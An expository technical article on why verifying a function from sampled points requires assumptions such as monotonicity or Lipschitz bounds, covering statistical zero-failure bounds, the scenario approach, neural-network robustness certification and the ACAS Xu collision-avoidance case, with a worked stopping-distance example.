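# Why guarantees beyond sampled points need assumptions on the function: monotonicity, Lipschitz bounds and the limits of sampling-based verification

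## Why can a bound checked at finitely many points fail elsewhere?

Sampling-based verification means judging a function from its outputs at a finite number of inputs. Engineers apply it to physical models, computer programs, controllers and trained neural networks, usually to support a claim such as "the output never exceeds this limit". The checks show whether the claim holds at the tested inputs, but determining whether it holds at any other input requires some knowledge of how the function behaves between them.

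In practice that knowledge is usually monotonicity or Lipschitz continuity. A function is monotone if its output never falls when an input rises. It is Lipschitz continuous if its output changes by at most a fixed amount per unit change in the input.

### Basic terms

The outputs of the target function f must stay within a limit M for every input in its domain D. An engineer has black-box access to f when she can evaluate it at inputs of her choice but cannot inspect how it computes. The margin at a checked input x is M − f(x), the distance from f(x) to the limit.

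Some functions take too much time or memory to evaluate in service, so engineers replace them with a surrogate, a model that is easier to compute, often a neural network. Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe (2021), in *Overestimation learning with guarantees*, build surrogates that must never underestimate the original function. One application they list is the braking distance of an autonomous vehicle, where an underestimate could kill someone.

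A whole-domain guarantee is a proof that f(x) ≤ M for every x in D, with no exceptions. A statistical guarantee is weaker: with a stated confidence, the bound fails on at most a stated share of the inputs drawn from a given distribution. The violation probability is the probability that an input drawn from that distribution breaks the bound. For a tolerated share ε and a confidence of 1 − δ, a statistical guarantee has the form

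P( P( f(x) > M ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over a fresh input x, and the outer one is over the engineer's random draw of samples. In *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) survey methods for verifying systems from data and sort the guarantees by their basis: random sampling, Lipschitz continuity, or a structural property such as monotonicity. They point out that the inner probability allows rare but critical violations, which are unacceptable in some safety-critical applications.

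For functions of several inputs the definition of monotone needs some care. Write x ≤ x′ when every component of x is at most the matching component of x′. Then f is monotone (more exactly, non-decreasing) if

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever x ≤ x′.

Many pairs of inputs are not comparable in this order. If x has the higher speed and x′ the heavier load, monotonicity alone does not determine which output is larger.

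A Lipschitz constant of f is a number L such that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′ in D,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. For a differentiable function of one variable on an interval, the smallest such L is the steepest slope, up or down, that the function comes near anywhere on the interval. A cover is a finite set of boxes or balls that together contain the whole domain. Both assumptions work through covers: a check at one point of each piece, together with the assumption, limits the values over the entire piece.

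### Why engineers sample at all

Aircraft collision avoidance shows how sampling can become the main evidence for a safety-critical function. ACAS X is a family of systems that warn an aircraft of a nearby intruder and advise a manoeuvre. Its designers computed the advice in advance by optimising over a grid of possible encounters, and stored it as a large numeric table. The table grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe an encounter, and certified avionics hardware has little memory. Julian (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained a neural network to approximate the table, which cut storage by a factor of 1,000. The evidence that the network was good enough came from simulation.

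*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes networks that replace the advisory tables in two open-source imitations of the ACAS X prototypes. For the system that advises climbs and descents, nine networks totaling 103 KB replaced a 1.22 GB table and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. For the system that advises turns, 40 networks totaling 442 KB replaced a 40.6 MB table and gave the same advisory 97.9% of the time. The paper also states that simulations cannot guarantee that a network will act correctly in every encounter, because they cover only a finite number of encounters.

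Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, showed that this worry was justified for an early compressed version of ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Even so, their method, which works backwards from collision states, usually found a near mid-air collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path.

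They then tried to find such cases by random simulation, in one hundred batches of 1.5 million encounters each. With both aircraft at the same altitude, the batches averaged 17.07 unsafe encounters each. With the aircraft closing vertically as well, the average was 0.07, or about seven unsafe encounters in 150 million. More than nine in ten of these batches must have contained none, so an engineer who ran only one would most likely have missed the problem. In the unsafe encounters from this second set, the own aircraft flew no faster than 343 ft/s, whereas the backward search produced a collision at 964.1 ft/s.

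### A stopping distance that passes every check

A much smaller function shows the same failure in full. Let the stopping distance of a car, in metres, at speed v in metres per second be

d(v) = v + v²/10, for v from 0 to 30.

The term v is the distance covered during one second of reaction time, and v²/10 is the braking distance at a deceleration of 5 m/s². The claim is that d never exceeds 125 m. An engineer with black-box access checks this at speeds of 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 m/s. The largest value she finds is 120 m, at 30 m/s, which leaves a margin of 5 m.

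Now suppose that the function in the box was a different one:

e(v) = d(v) + 30 · max(0, 1 − |v − 27|).

The added term is a triangular bump, 30 m high, centred on 27 m/s. It is zero below 26 m/s and above 28 m/s. The engineer checked no speed between those two, so the results are exactly the same.

| Speed v (m/s) | Checked | d(v) (m) | e(v) (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | yes | 7.5 | 7.5 |
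| 10 | yes | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | yes | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 20 | yes | 60 | 60 |
| 25 | yes | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 27 | no | 99.9 | 129.9 |
| 30 | yes | 120 | 120 |

At 27 m/s the altered car needs 129.9 m, which exceeds the limit. It exceeds the limit only between about 26.87 and 27.21 m/s, or about 1.1% of the range. An eighth check at 27 m/s would detect this bump, but a similar bump could then be added around 28.5 m/s, or between any other two neighbouring checks.

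### The general proof

A sampling-based procedure evaluates a function f at finitely many points of an infinite domain D, then either certifies the bound f ≤ M or declines to. If nothing is assumed about f, any such procedure that certifies even one function also certifies one that breaks the bound.

Let f be a function that the procedure certifies, and let x₁, …, xₙ be the inputs it evaluated. Since D is infinite, it contains some input x\* not on this list. Let g equal f everywhere except at x\*, where g(x\*) = M + 1. We then run the procedure on g.

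The same failure can occur when the procedure is adaptive, meaning that it chooses each input based on earlier results. When run on g, it starts at x₁ again, because the first input depends on no results. Since g(x₁) = f(x₁), it then chooses the same second input x₂, where f and g also agree, and the same reasoning applies to every later input. After n evaluations, the procedure has the same results for g as it had for f, so it certifies g even though g(x\*) exceeds M.

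A procedure that never certifies a false bound must therefore decline every time, including for functions that do respect the limit.

Choosing the inputs at random does not remove the problem. Suppose the domain is split into N separate pieces and the procedure evaluates f at most n times. Each run visits at most n pieces, so whatever the rule for drawing the points, some piece is visited with probability at most n/N. If f is altered by adding a bump in that piece, a run with a million evaluations and a billion pieces misses the bump with probability at least 99.9%. Random samples do support a confidence bound on the violation probability, but a sufficiently thin bump is compatible with any such bound above zero.

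### Continuity and smoothness do not close the gap

The function e is continuous, so the failure does not depend on erratic functions that no physical system would produce. In several dimensions, the same bump is h · max(0, 1 − ‖x − x\*‖/r), where h is its height and the radius r is smaller than the distance from x\* to the nearest checked input.

Nor does it help to require that the function has derivatives of every order. Replace the triangle by a wave:

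s(v) = d(v) + 30 · sin²(πv/5).

The sine vanishes at every multiple of 5, so all seven checks again return the original values, and s is infinitely differentiable. At 27.5 m/s it equals 103.125 + 30 = 133.125 m. If the engineer halves the spacing of her checks to 2.5 m/s, a wave with sin²(πv/2.5) passes them all. For irregularly spaced checks, one can use the standard smooth bump exp(1 − 1/(1 − t²)), with t = (v − v\*)/r. It equals 1 at the unchecked speed v\*, falls to 0 at a distance r from v\*, and stays at 0 beyond that. It is also infinitely differentiable.

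Grover, Křetínský and colleagues (2020) faced the same problem in a harder setting in *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes*. They want reliable bounds on the probability of reaching a goal in models of step-by-step decisions with random outcomes and a continuum of possible states. They argue that safely extrapolating from finitely many observations to an uncountable set requires some form of continuity. Plain continuity is too weak, because it rules out jumps but doesn't limit the rate of change. Their example is sin(1/x) for x > 0, which is continuous but swings between −1 and 1 ever faster as x approaches zero.

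They also show that knowing a Lipschitz constant exists is not enough. They construct a process in which the probability of reaching the goal is a periodic, Lipschitz continuous function of the starting state. For any finite number of samples, they can choose the function's period and shape so that every sample returns 1, whatever the probability is at the states in between. The wave s above has the same effect in the car example.

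Every continuously differentiable function on a closed and bounded domain has a finite Lipschitz constant, so knowing only that such a constant exists adds nothing to knowing that the function is smooth. Smoothness excludes the triangular bump, which has corners at 26, 27 and 28 m/s, but allows the wave and the exponential bump. A numerical limit on the slope can exclude those too. A bump of height h and radius r must have a slope of at least h/r somewhere on its side, so a limit on the total slope prevents a tall bump from being thin. Checks can then be placed close enough together that no dangerous bump fits between them.

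### From an assumption to a certificate: the envelope

One recipe covers monotonicity, Lipschitz continuity and any other assumption. Write the assumption as a class F of functions to which f belongs. Given the checked inputs and their values, keep only those members of F that agree with f at every checked input. At each x in the domain, record the highest and the lowest value that the remaining functions take:

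U(x) = sup { g(x) : g in F, g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ) for all i },

and the same with the infimum for the lower curve. (The supremum is the least upper bound, which is the maximum if there is one.) The two curves form the envelope. The rule is to certify the bound if U(x) ≤ M at every x in D, and otherwise to decline.

The rule is sound because f is one of the remaining functions, so f(x) ≤ U(x). No sound method can certify more bounds from the same data and assumption. If U(x) > M at some x, then some function in F fits all the data and exceeds M there, and any method that certified the bound for f would also wrongly certify it for that function. Without any assumption, F contains every function and U is infinite at each unchecked input, which gives the impossibility proof as a special case. The same happens if F contains all continuous functions, or all infinitely differentiable ones.

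If the car's stopping distance never falls as speed rises, its value at 27 m/s lies between its values at 25 and 30 m/s, which are 87.5 and 120 m. If instead we assume that its slope never exceeds 7, the true maximum of 1 + v/5 on this range, the value at 27 m/s is at most 14 m above 87.5 m and at most 21 m below 120 m, so it lies between 99 and 101.5 m. The true value is 99.9 m, and the altered value of 129.9 m lies outside both ranges.

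The altered function breaks both assumptions. It falls from 129.9 m at 27 m/s to 106.4 m at 28 m/s, so it is not monotone. As the speed rises to 27 m/s, the function's slope reaches 36.4, more than five times the limit of 7. The wave s also breaks both assumptions.

Over the whole range, the upper curve peaks at 120 m under monotonicity and at 121.25 m under the slope limit, so the seven checks with either assumption are enough to certify the limit of 125 m. If the limit were 121 m, monotonicity would still be enough but the slope limit would not, even though the true stopping distance never exceeds 120 m. Failure to certify a limit means only that the data and the assumption don't rule out a violation.

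Gauffriau and colleagues write that to extend a guarantee from their chosen points to the whole domain, they "necessarily" have to assume something about the reference function, and they choose monotonicity. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example of how such an assumption helps. If a function is a sum of monotone functions, one for each input variable, its maximum over a box lies at a corner of the box. The paper describes this result as a reduction of "a universal quantifier to finitely many checks under an explicit structural assumption", where the universal quantifier is the phrase "for every input" in the claim being checked.

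The samples cannot show that the assumption holds. The seven values of the altered function rise steadily, and the steepest slope between neighbouring checks is 6.5, comfortably below 7, so the function looks monotone and never too steep. The engineer has to justify the assumption in some other way, such as from the physics of braking or the design of the program.

### Computer inputs are finite

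Real software has a finite domain because a computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so in principle an engineer could test every input. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that, in the same essay, he granted that a function with finitely many inputs can be verified by testing every one.

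When a function has few enough possible inputs, people check them all. In *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single Precision*, Zimmermann (2020) examined library routines such as sine and logarithm in the 32-bit format, which has 4,278,190,080 finite values. He ran each one-input routine on every finite value and compared the results with the correctly rounded ones. At a billion evaluations per second, testing one routine this way takes just over four seconds.

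The 64-bit format has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ values, and at the same rate the sweep takes about 585 years. Restricting the car's speed to between 0 and 30 still leaves about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ values, which take about 147 years to check. Two 64-bit inputs have 2¹²⁸ combinations, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and checking them all takes roughly 10²² years. Each further 64-bit input multiplies the count by 1.8 × 10¹⁹. The prototype that Bak and Tran examined takes five continuous quantities as input, and even at 32 bits each they have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

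The impossibility proof needs only one unchecked input, so it applies unchanged to a finite domain unless every input is checked. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Extended Double and Quadruple Precision* labels the largest errors it finds as true upper bounds for one-input functions in single precision, where a full search is feasible. For higher precisions, or for functions of two inputs, it uses a black-box search for the worst case, and the errors found are only lower bounds on the real maximum.

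Changing the function can make exhaustive testing practical. In *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*, Jia and Rinard (2021) put a rounding step in front of a collision-avoidance network so that it receives only inputs from a fixed grid. The grid has 32 distances, 41 bearings, 41 headings and four speeds for each aircraft, which makes 860,672 combinations. Testing every combination took 0.384 seconds for a small network and 0.866 seconds for a larger one on a single processor core. The rounding makes the output constant around each grid point, so the guarantee also holds between grid points. It covers only the rounded network, so the aircraft must use that version. Jia and Rinard recommend the method only where there are few inputs and coarse rounding leaves enough accuracy.

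### Reading the code instead of sampling it

The impossibility proof also depends on black-box access. Someone who can read the program may do better, and Dijkstra based his case for proving programs correct on this. His *On the reliability of programs* argues that debugging is an inadequate way to get correct programs and that programmers must prove them correct. *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970) holds that a black box cannot be convincingly shown to be correct, and concludes that "our only hope lies in not regarding the mechanism as a black box".

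For speeds between 0 and 30, the first term of the car's formula, v + v²/10, lies between 0 and 30 and the second between 0 and 90. The sum therefore cannot exceed 120, which proves the bound over the whole domain without sampling. For the altered formula, the same arithmetic includes the bump and gives an upper limit of 150, which is too high to prove the bound. Narrowing the speed to between 26 and 28 gives a range from 93.6 to 136.4, which suggests that the problem is in that interval.

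Verifiers for neural networks extend this idea to thousands of operations. They push ranges of inputs through the network's layers, or translate the layers into equations and search for a solution that breaks the bound. They don't need to assume monotonicity or a Lipschitz constant separately, because they can work out the function's structure from the code, which isn't available for a black box. But verifying a neural network is an NP-complete problem, as Jia and Rinard note, so known exact methods need exponential time in the worst case. On one safety property, a verifier called ReluVal took 0.622 seconds for their small network and 171 seconds for the larger one. Jia and Rinard also warn that many verifiers don't model rounding errors accurately and can therefore return wrong verdicts.

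Reading the code is also not always possible, because a supplier may withhold it and a car's brakes have none. In the collision-avoidance work, only the network could be inspected, so Julian and Kochenderfer had to combine an analysis of the network with a limit on the aircraft's acceleration. For the climb-and-descend system, they divided the space of encounters into 653,600 cells and used ReluVal to find every advisory that the networks could issue in each cell. This took 52.5 million queries and 5.54 hours of processor time. They then computed where the aircraft could be one second later, given those advisories and the acceleration limit, and repeated the step until no new cells appeared.

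With an intruder in level flight and accelerations within 5 ft/s² of the nominal response, no collision cell was reachable. When the limit was raised to 6 ft/s², the proof failed, but the real system might still have been safe because the method overestimates what the aircraft can do. The acceleration limit could not be derived from the network, so it had to be assumed. This assumption is itself a Lipschitz bound on vertical speed as a function of time.

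## What do random samples guarantee without assumptions on the function?

An engineer who cannot read the code and has no grounds for assuming anything about the function can still test it on random inputs. If every input passes, she gets a statistical guarantee, even if the function jumps, oscillates or contains a narrow bump. The guarantee requires her to draw the inputs independently from the distribution the claim is about.

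### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the violation probability. Each draw passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent draws all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is larger than ε, this is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. The engineer therefore picks n large enough that

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, which means n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε), or roughly ln(1/δ)/ε.

If all n draws then pass, she can state with confidence 1 − δ that the violation probability is at most ε. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n passes with no failures support an upper bound of about 3/n on the violation probability.

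| Tolerated share ε | Draws at 95% confidence | Draws at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion |

The required number of draws, n, grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so more confidence takes few extra draws. But n also grows in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the tolerated share of failures doubles it. The number of input variables doesn't affect n, because each draw counts only as a pass or a failure.

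The altered stopping distance e(v) exceeds its limit in a narrow band of speeds, 1.14% of the range. If the engineer draws 100 speeds uniformly, the chance that all of them miss the band and she sees no failure is 0.9886¹⁰⁰, or about 32%. In that case, she can correctly conclude that at most 3.0% of speeds break the limit. To have a 95% chance of hitting the band at least once, she needs 261 draws.

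The 95% describes the testing procedure, which a function with a violation probability above ε would pass at most 5% of the time. It isn't the probability that this particular function is acceptable, which also depends on how plausible a bad function was before the test. The 95% also applies only to a single test. A function that passes one batch with probability 5% has a 64% chance of passing at least one of twenty fresh batches, so an engineer who reports only the batch that passed does not have this guarantee.

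The bound also requires that no draw fails. Many systems fail occasionally, so they have to be tested for whether they fail less often than some threshold. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, calculate that standard formulas require more than 55 million samples to decide whether a failure rate is below 10%, with a precision of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence. Testing a large image classifier on that many samples would take over 1,083 hours on a graphics processor. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of samples. Their tool, PROVERO, needs fewer samples when the true rate is far from the threshold.

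### When the samples also choose the design

The zero-failure bound assumes that the function was fixed before the samples were drawn. Engineers often also use samples to choose a design, and a design tuned to a set of samples will pass on those samples. The scenario approach corrects for this.

Suppose the engineer must set the shortest following distance θ that covers the stopping distance at nearly all speeds. She draws n speeds and chooses the smallest θ that covers them all, which is the largest stopping distance in the sample. More generally, θ can be a list of k numbers, such as the dimensions of a part or the settings of a controller. She then minimises an objective subject to one constraint h(xᵢ, θ) ≤ 0 for each sampled condition xᵢ. The constraint must be convex in θ, so that any weighted average of two acceptable designs is also acceptable, but it can depend on x in any way.

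Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, a toolbox for verifying neural networks by sampling, state the theorem in this form. If

n ≥ (1/ε) · e/(e − 1) · (ln(1/δ) + k),

where e is here the base of natural logarithms, then with confidence 1 − δ the chosen design breaks its constraint with probability at most ε. The term k is the price of tuning, since every adjustable number gives the design one more way to fit the sample. The theorem does not make θ safe in all conditions, and the sampled optimum need not be the cheapest design that meets the probability requirement.

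When ε and δ are both 0.001, the formula gives 12,510 samples for one design variable and about 26,700 for ten. These numbers are sufficient but can be somewhat higher than necessary. When θ is just the largest of n values, the chance that it fails too often is again at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so 6,905 samples are enough.

Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues compare this with estimating the whole distribution of outputs to within 0.001, which takes 3,800,452 samples at the same confidence. They test both methods on a small network with very heavy-tailed inputs, and both confirm that at least 99.9% of outputs lie within 20,000 units of the origin. The smallest radius the scenario method could give was about 16,200, because it has to contain the most extreme sample. The estimate from 3.8 million samples gave a radius of about 770, but because of its 0.001 error allowance, only 99.8% of outputs are proven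 to lie within that radius.

### Certifying a classifier's robustness

A classifier is robust at an input if no small change to that input alters the predicted class. No useful classifier is robust everywhere, since some inputs lie next to the boundary between two classes. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, therefore restrict the claim to confident predictions, where confidence is the score the network assigns to its chosen class. They ask how often an input with confidence of at least κ has robustness below ρ.

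They draw inputs independently from the data distribution and pass each one to a local oracle, a procedure that returns the distance to the nearest input with a different class. Whatever the size of the image, each draw becomes a pair of numbers, its robustness and its confidence. A counterexample to a claim (ρ, κ) is a pair with robustness below ρ and confidence of at least κ, so the counterexamples occupy one quadrant of the plane.

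The zero-failure bound would cover one quadrant chosen in advance. Blohm and colleagues want a single sample to work for all quadrants, so that they can read off the best supported ρ for each κ afterwards. For this they need an ε-net, a finite set of points that includes at least one from every region in a given family that has probability at least ε. The number of random draws needed to produce an ε-net depends on the family's complexity, as measured by its VC dimension. This is the size of the largest set of points from which the regions can pick out every subset, and for these quadrants it is 2. Because the quadrants are regions in the plane of pairs, the number of pixels, the number of classes and the size of the network don't enter the formula.

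If the sample contains no counterexample to (ρ, κ), then with confidence 1 − δ

P( robustness < ρ, given confidence ≥ κ ) < ε / p_min,

for all ρ and for every κ up to a ceiling that the sample determines. Here p_min is a lower bound on the share of inputs that reach the confidence κ. Above the ceiling such inputs are too scarce in the sample to support the statement.

With ε = 0.0001, p_min = 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the certified share is 1% and the method needs 989,534 draws. A single quadrant fixed beforehand would need about 53,000 draws at the same ε and the same share of δ, so covering all quadrants requires nearly nineteen times as many.

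Blohm and colleagues tested the procedure on 40 networks trained on the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10. The largest network had about 9.5 million parameters. They ran the procedure 230 times and compared the resulting bounds with 10,000 unseen test images. The test images were consistent with the guarantee in 211 runs. Several of the 19 exceptions came from the same splits of the data, which they attribute to a mismatch in distribution because they had imitated fresh data by adding noise to validation images.

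What the result means depends on the oracle. In 150 of the runs, the oracle was an attack that searches for a nearby input with a different class. Because an attack can miss the closest such input and can therefore overstate robustness, the certificate in these runs covers only robustness against that attack. The other 80 runs used a verifier that returns a proven safe radius. Of these, 78 were consistent, compared with 133 of the 150 attack runs. The two sets used different networks and values of ε, so the oracle may not explain the difference.

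### Sampling inside a verifier

Random samples can also replace one step of a proof. Verifiers based on bound propagation compute, for each neuron, an interval that contains every value it can take over a region of inputs. If the interval includes both negative and positive values, the neuron's response has a kink, and the verifier encloses it between two straight lines. It then combines these lines into linear bounds on the network's output. Wide intervals put the lines far apart, which makes the bounds looser, and this looseness accumulates from layer to layer.

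In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) replace the proven intervals with sampled ones. Their method, PT-LiRPA, draws random inputs from the region, records the smallest and largest value at each neuron, and gives these to an ordinary verifier. In a toy network with two inputs, the true output ranges from −33.0 to 18.9. Simple interval arithmetic gives −56 to 32. A standard linear method gives −42 to 24.3, or −34.4 to 24.2 when it uses intervals from 10,000 samples.

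The gain comes with less certainty, because a sampled interval can never be wider than the true one and is usually narrower. Straight lines drawn for it may therefore fail to enclose the neuron's response at some inputs. The algebra after that step is as rigorous as before, but it starts from intervals that hold only statistically. In the basic version of the guarantee, with a chosen confidence, the output bounds hold on at least a chosen fraction R of the region.

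The sample size for one neuron is ln(1 − ψ)/ln R, where ψ is the confidence. This is the zero-failure formula with R for 1 − ε and ψ for 1 − δ, and it covers only one end of an interval. Covering both ends with 95% confidence and 95% coverage takes 93 draws instead of 59, so the published sample sizes are somewhat too small for the stated guarantee. Marzari and colleagues also tighten the requirement on each interval so that the intervals of all neurons hold simultaneously, and the number of draws therefore rises with the size of the network.

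### A rare mode that the test misses

How useful a passed test is depends on how the function is used afterwards. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies a code world model, a program written by a large language model to predict how a physical system will respond to actions. The program is accepted if it reproduces a sample of recorded runs, and a planner then uses it to choose actions.

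Suppose the program omits one mode of behaviour, such as a cart hitting a wall. If a random test run triggers the mode with probability r, the probability that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. The zero-failure bound uses the same quantity, which here is the probability of accepting the faulty program. If the program was written from one sample and tested on a separate one, the omission goes unnoticed in this way only if the mode is absent from both, so the exponent becomes the sum of the two sample sizes.

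In the main experiment, a cart can reach a small reward on its left, but a wall blocks a larger one on its right. The faulty program is the same as the true one except that it lacks the wall. Moving the wall farther away makes random runs less likely to touch it.

| Wall position | Chance that a random run hits the wall | Chance that 40 runs all miss it | Return with the faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|
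| 2 | 31.7% | 0.00002% | 0.00001 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.00002 |
| 6 | 4.4% | 17% | 0.0004 |
| 8 | 1.1% | 63% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.24% | 91% | 0.94 |

A planner with the true model earned 17.77 on average. With the faulty model, it drove into the wall in every episode, at every wall position, and stayed there, still planning a route through it. Random runs rarely encountered the wall, but this didn't prevent the failure, because the planner headed for exactly the region where the model was wrong. The same thing happened with a pendulum that had a hard stop.

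Aguilar Martín also had language models write the programs. On the cart and the pendulum, whenever the sample lacked the mode, the program lacked it too, passed the test and misled the planner. When the sample contained the mode, OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts. None of the 156 programs for a two-dimensional patch that stops a moving object recovered the patch's shape, even though the samples included contacts with it. The systems are small simulations, but the law for missing a mode holds for any test with independent runs.

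The same work proves a coverage certificate for models with a known limit on steepness. If the true system and the model both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L and differ by η at one point, their difference shrinks by at most 2L per unit of distance, so they differ by more than a tolerance τ throughout a ball of radius (η − τ)/(2L). A test that covers the space finely enough is likely to include a point in that ball. If L is at most 5.77, the certificate for the cart's test excludes, with high confidence, an error as large as the wall's in the region it covers. At L = 5.77, the ball's radius is about 0.36.

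The certificate does not apply to the real wall, because the wall stops the cart instantly and no finite Lipschitz constant L describes a jump. Its coverage is also weak, since only 1.9% of the misled planner's queries to its model fell in the region that the random runs covered well enough to certify.

### Changes in the distribution

A violation probability applies to one distribution of inputs and can be quite different under another. The planner's queries are an extreme case of this. For the altered car, 1.14% of speeds fail if speeds are uniform between 0 and 30 m/s. The failure rate rises to 17% on a motorway where speeds are uniform between 26 and 28 m/s, and falls to zero in a town where nobody exceeds 14 m/s.

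If the engineer can bound the difference between the test distribution and the distribution in service, she can adjust the guarantee. The total variation distance Λ between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If the violation probability is at most ε under the test distribution, it is at most ε + Λ in service. With Λ = 0.001, three billion draws without a violation support a bound of about one in a thousand instead of one in a billion.

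For the robustness certificate, Blohm and colleagues prove that a shift of Λ changes the bound from ε/p_min to (ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ). With ε = 0.0001 and p_min = 0.01, a shift of 0.001 raises the bound from 1% to about 12%. At a shift of 0.005, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Measuring Λ that accurately for real images would be difficult.

No such correction helps against an adversary who searches for failures. If a failing input exists and the adversary can find it, the adversary can choose it every time, so the violation probability on the adversary's inputs is 1.

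### Events rarer than the sample can show

An event with probability 1/n is absent from n draws about 37% of the time, and one ten times rarer is absent about 90% of the time. A sample that contains no such event therefore gives almost no evidence about events much rarer than 1/n. To estimate these, statisticians extrapolate from the spacing of the most extreme sampled values to how far the values beyond them might reach. This requires an assumption about the tail of the output distribution, usually that it follows one of the standard shapes of extreme value theory.

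PT-LiRPA has a stronger version that works this way. It widens each sampled interval so that the guarantee extends from a fraction R of the region to all of it. At the lower end, it subtracts

(Y₂ − Y₁) / ((1 − p)⁻ᵃ − 1),

where Y₁ and Y₂ are the smallest and second smallest sampled values, p is now the accepted chance of error, and a describes the shape of the tail, estimated from the same sample. Marzari and colleagues report that the method certified perturbations up to 3.62 times as large as those certified by worst-case verifiers.

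They report at least 99% confidence in these results, with p set to 0.01. But each neuron's range has two ends, so their own lower bound on the confidence for a network of m neurons is 1 − 2mp. At p = 0.01, that bound falls to zero at 50 neurons, and some of the networks they tested have 1,024 in a single layer. For 99% confidence with 1,000 neurons, p would have to be 0.000005.

The toy network also shows that the extrapolation can fall short. Applied directly to the output, the corrected samples gave an upper end of 18.83, still below the true maximum of 18.9. Marzari and colleagues cite this as a reason for combining the samples with bound propagation.

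However, extreme value theory describes what happens as the sample grows without limit, and a finite sample may not have reached that stage. If the bump in the car example is shrunk to a radius of 0.001 m/s but keeps its height of 30 m, there is an 82% chance that 3,000 uniform draws all miss it. The largest sampled values then cluster just below 120 m, and any sensible extrapolation puts the maximum close to 120 m, when it is actually 129.9 m. The tail assumption rules out such a bump in advance, as a slope limit would, but the sample cannot confirm either assumption.

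### When is a statistical guarantee enough?

Baluta and colleagues argue that in many applications it is enough to know that the chance of failure is small. They cite proposals for self-driving car safety standards that would set a maximum failure rate for the perception system. Sampling can check such a standard directly, without access to the network's internals, and on networks too large for exact verifiers. Marzari and colleagues add that a worst-case verifier rejects a region for one isolated bad input just as it does for a large unsafe area, although the practical risks may be very different.

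In some systems, only the average matters. For example, some classifiers take a vote over many randomly perturbed copies of an input, so a few bad points nearby do no harm as long as most copies give the right class. Baluta and colleagues note that the best network for such a scheme is the one with the smallest share of bad points near the input, even if another network's closest bad point is farther away. They also found that the perturbation size at which bad points stop being negligibly rare correlates strongly with the size at which well-known attacks succeed. Sampling is therefore useful for comparing networks, though it doesn't prove that an attack will fail.

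The argument is much weaker when the system runs very often or a single failure is catastrophic. If each use has a one in a thousand chance of failure, a thousand independent uses have a 63% chance of at least one failure. Lowering the bound on the failure probability to one in a billion requires three billion draws without a failure, which would take about 95 years on a single machine at one second per simulated run. In the collision-avoidance simulations of the previous section, a batch of 1.5 million encounters without a failure would have supported a bound of two in a million. The observed rate was about seven in 150 million, so the bound would have been correct, but the system would still have steered some aircraft into collisions.

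Failures in service may not be independent either. The altered car exceeds its limit at the same speeds every time, as does every other car with the same brakes. A driver who sets the cruise control to 27 m/s encounters the fault at every emergency stop, even though it affects only about one speed in ninety.

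## How does monotonicity extend a bound to the whole domain?

If a car's stopping distance never falls as its speed rises, the distance is longest at the highest speed. Under that assumption, a single evaluation at 30 m/s, the highest speed in the running example, proves that the car always stops within 120 m, and the other six checks are not needed for this bound.

### The corner rule

The same reasoning works for any number of inputs. Let a box contain every x with a ≤ x ≤ b, so that a is its lower corner and b its upper corner. If f is non-decreasing, then

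f(a) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) for every x in the box.

Since f takes both of these values, two evaluations give its exact minimum and maximum on the box. A box with ten inputs has 1,024 corners, but f only needs to be evaluated at these two.

Suppose the driver's reaction time t also varies, from 0.5 to 2 seconds, so the stopping distance is d(v, t) = t·v + v²/10. This distance increases with both inputs, so it is never more than its value at the upper corner, 30 m/s and 2 s, which is 150 m.

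This limit is too pessimistic if the upper corner never occurs in practice. Suppose the law keeps drivers from exceeding 20 m/s if their reaction times are above 1.5 s. Two boxes then cover the domain, one with reaction times up to 1.5 s and speeds up to 30 m/s, the other with reaction times up to 2 s and speeds up to 20 m/s. Their upper corners give 135 m and 80 m, so two evaluations lower the limit to 135 m.

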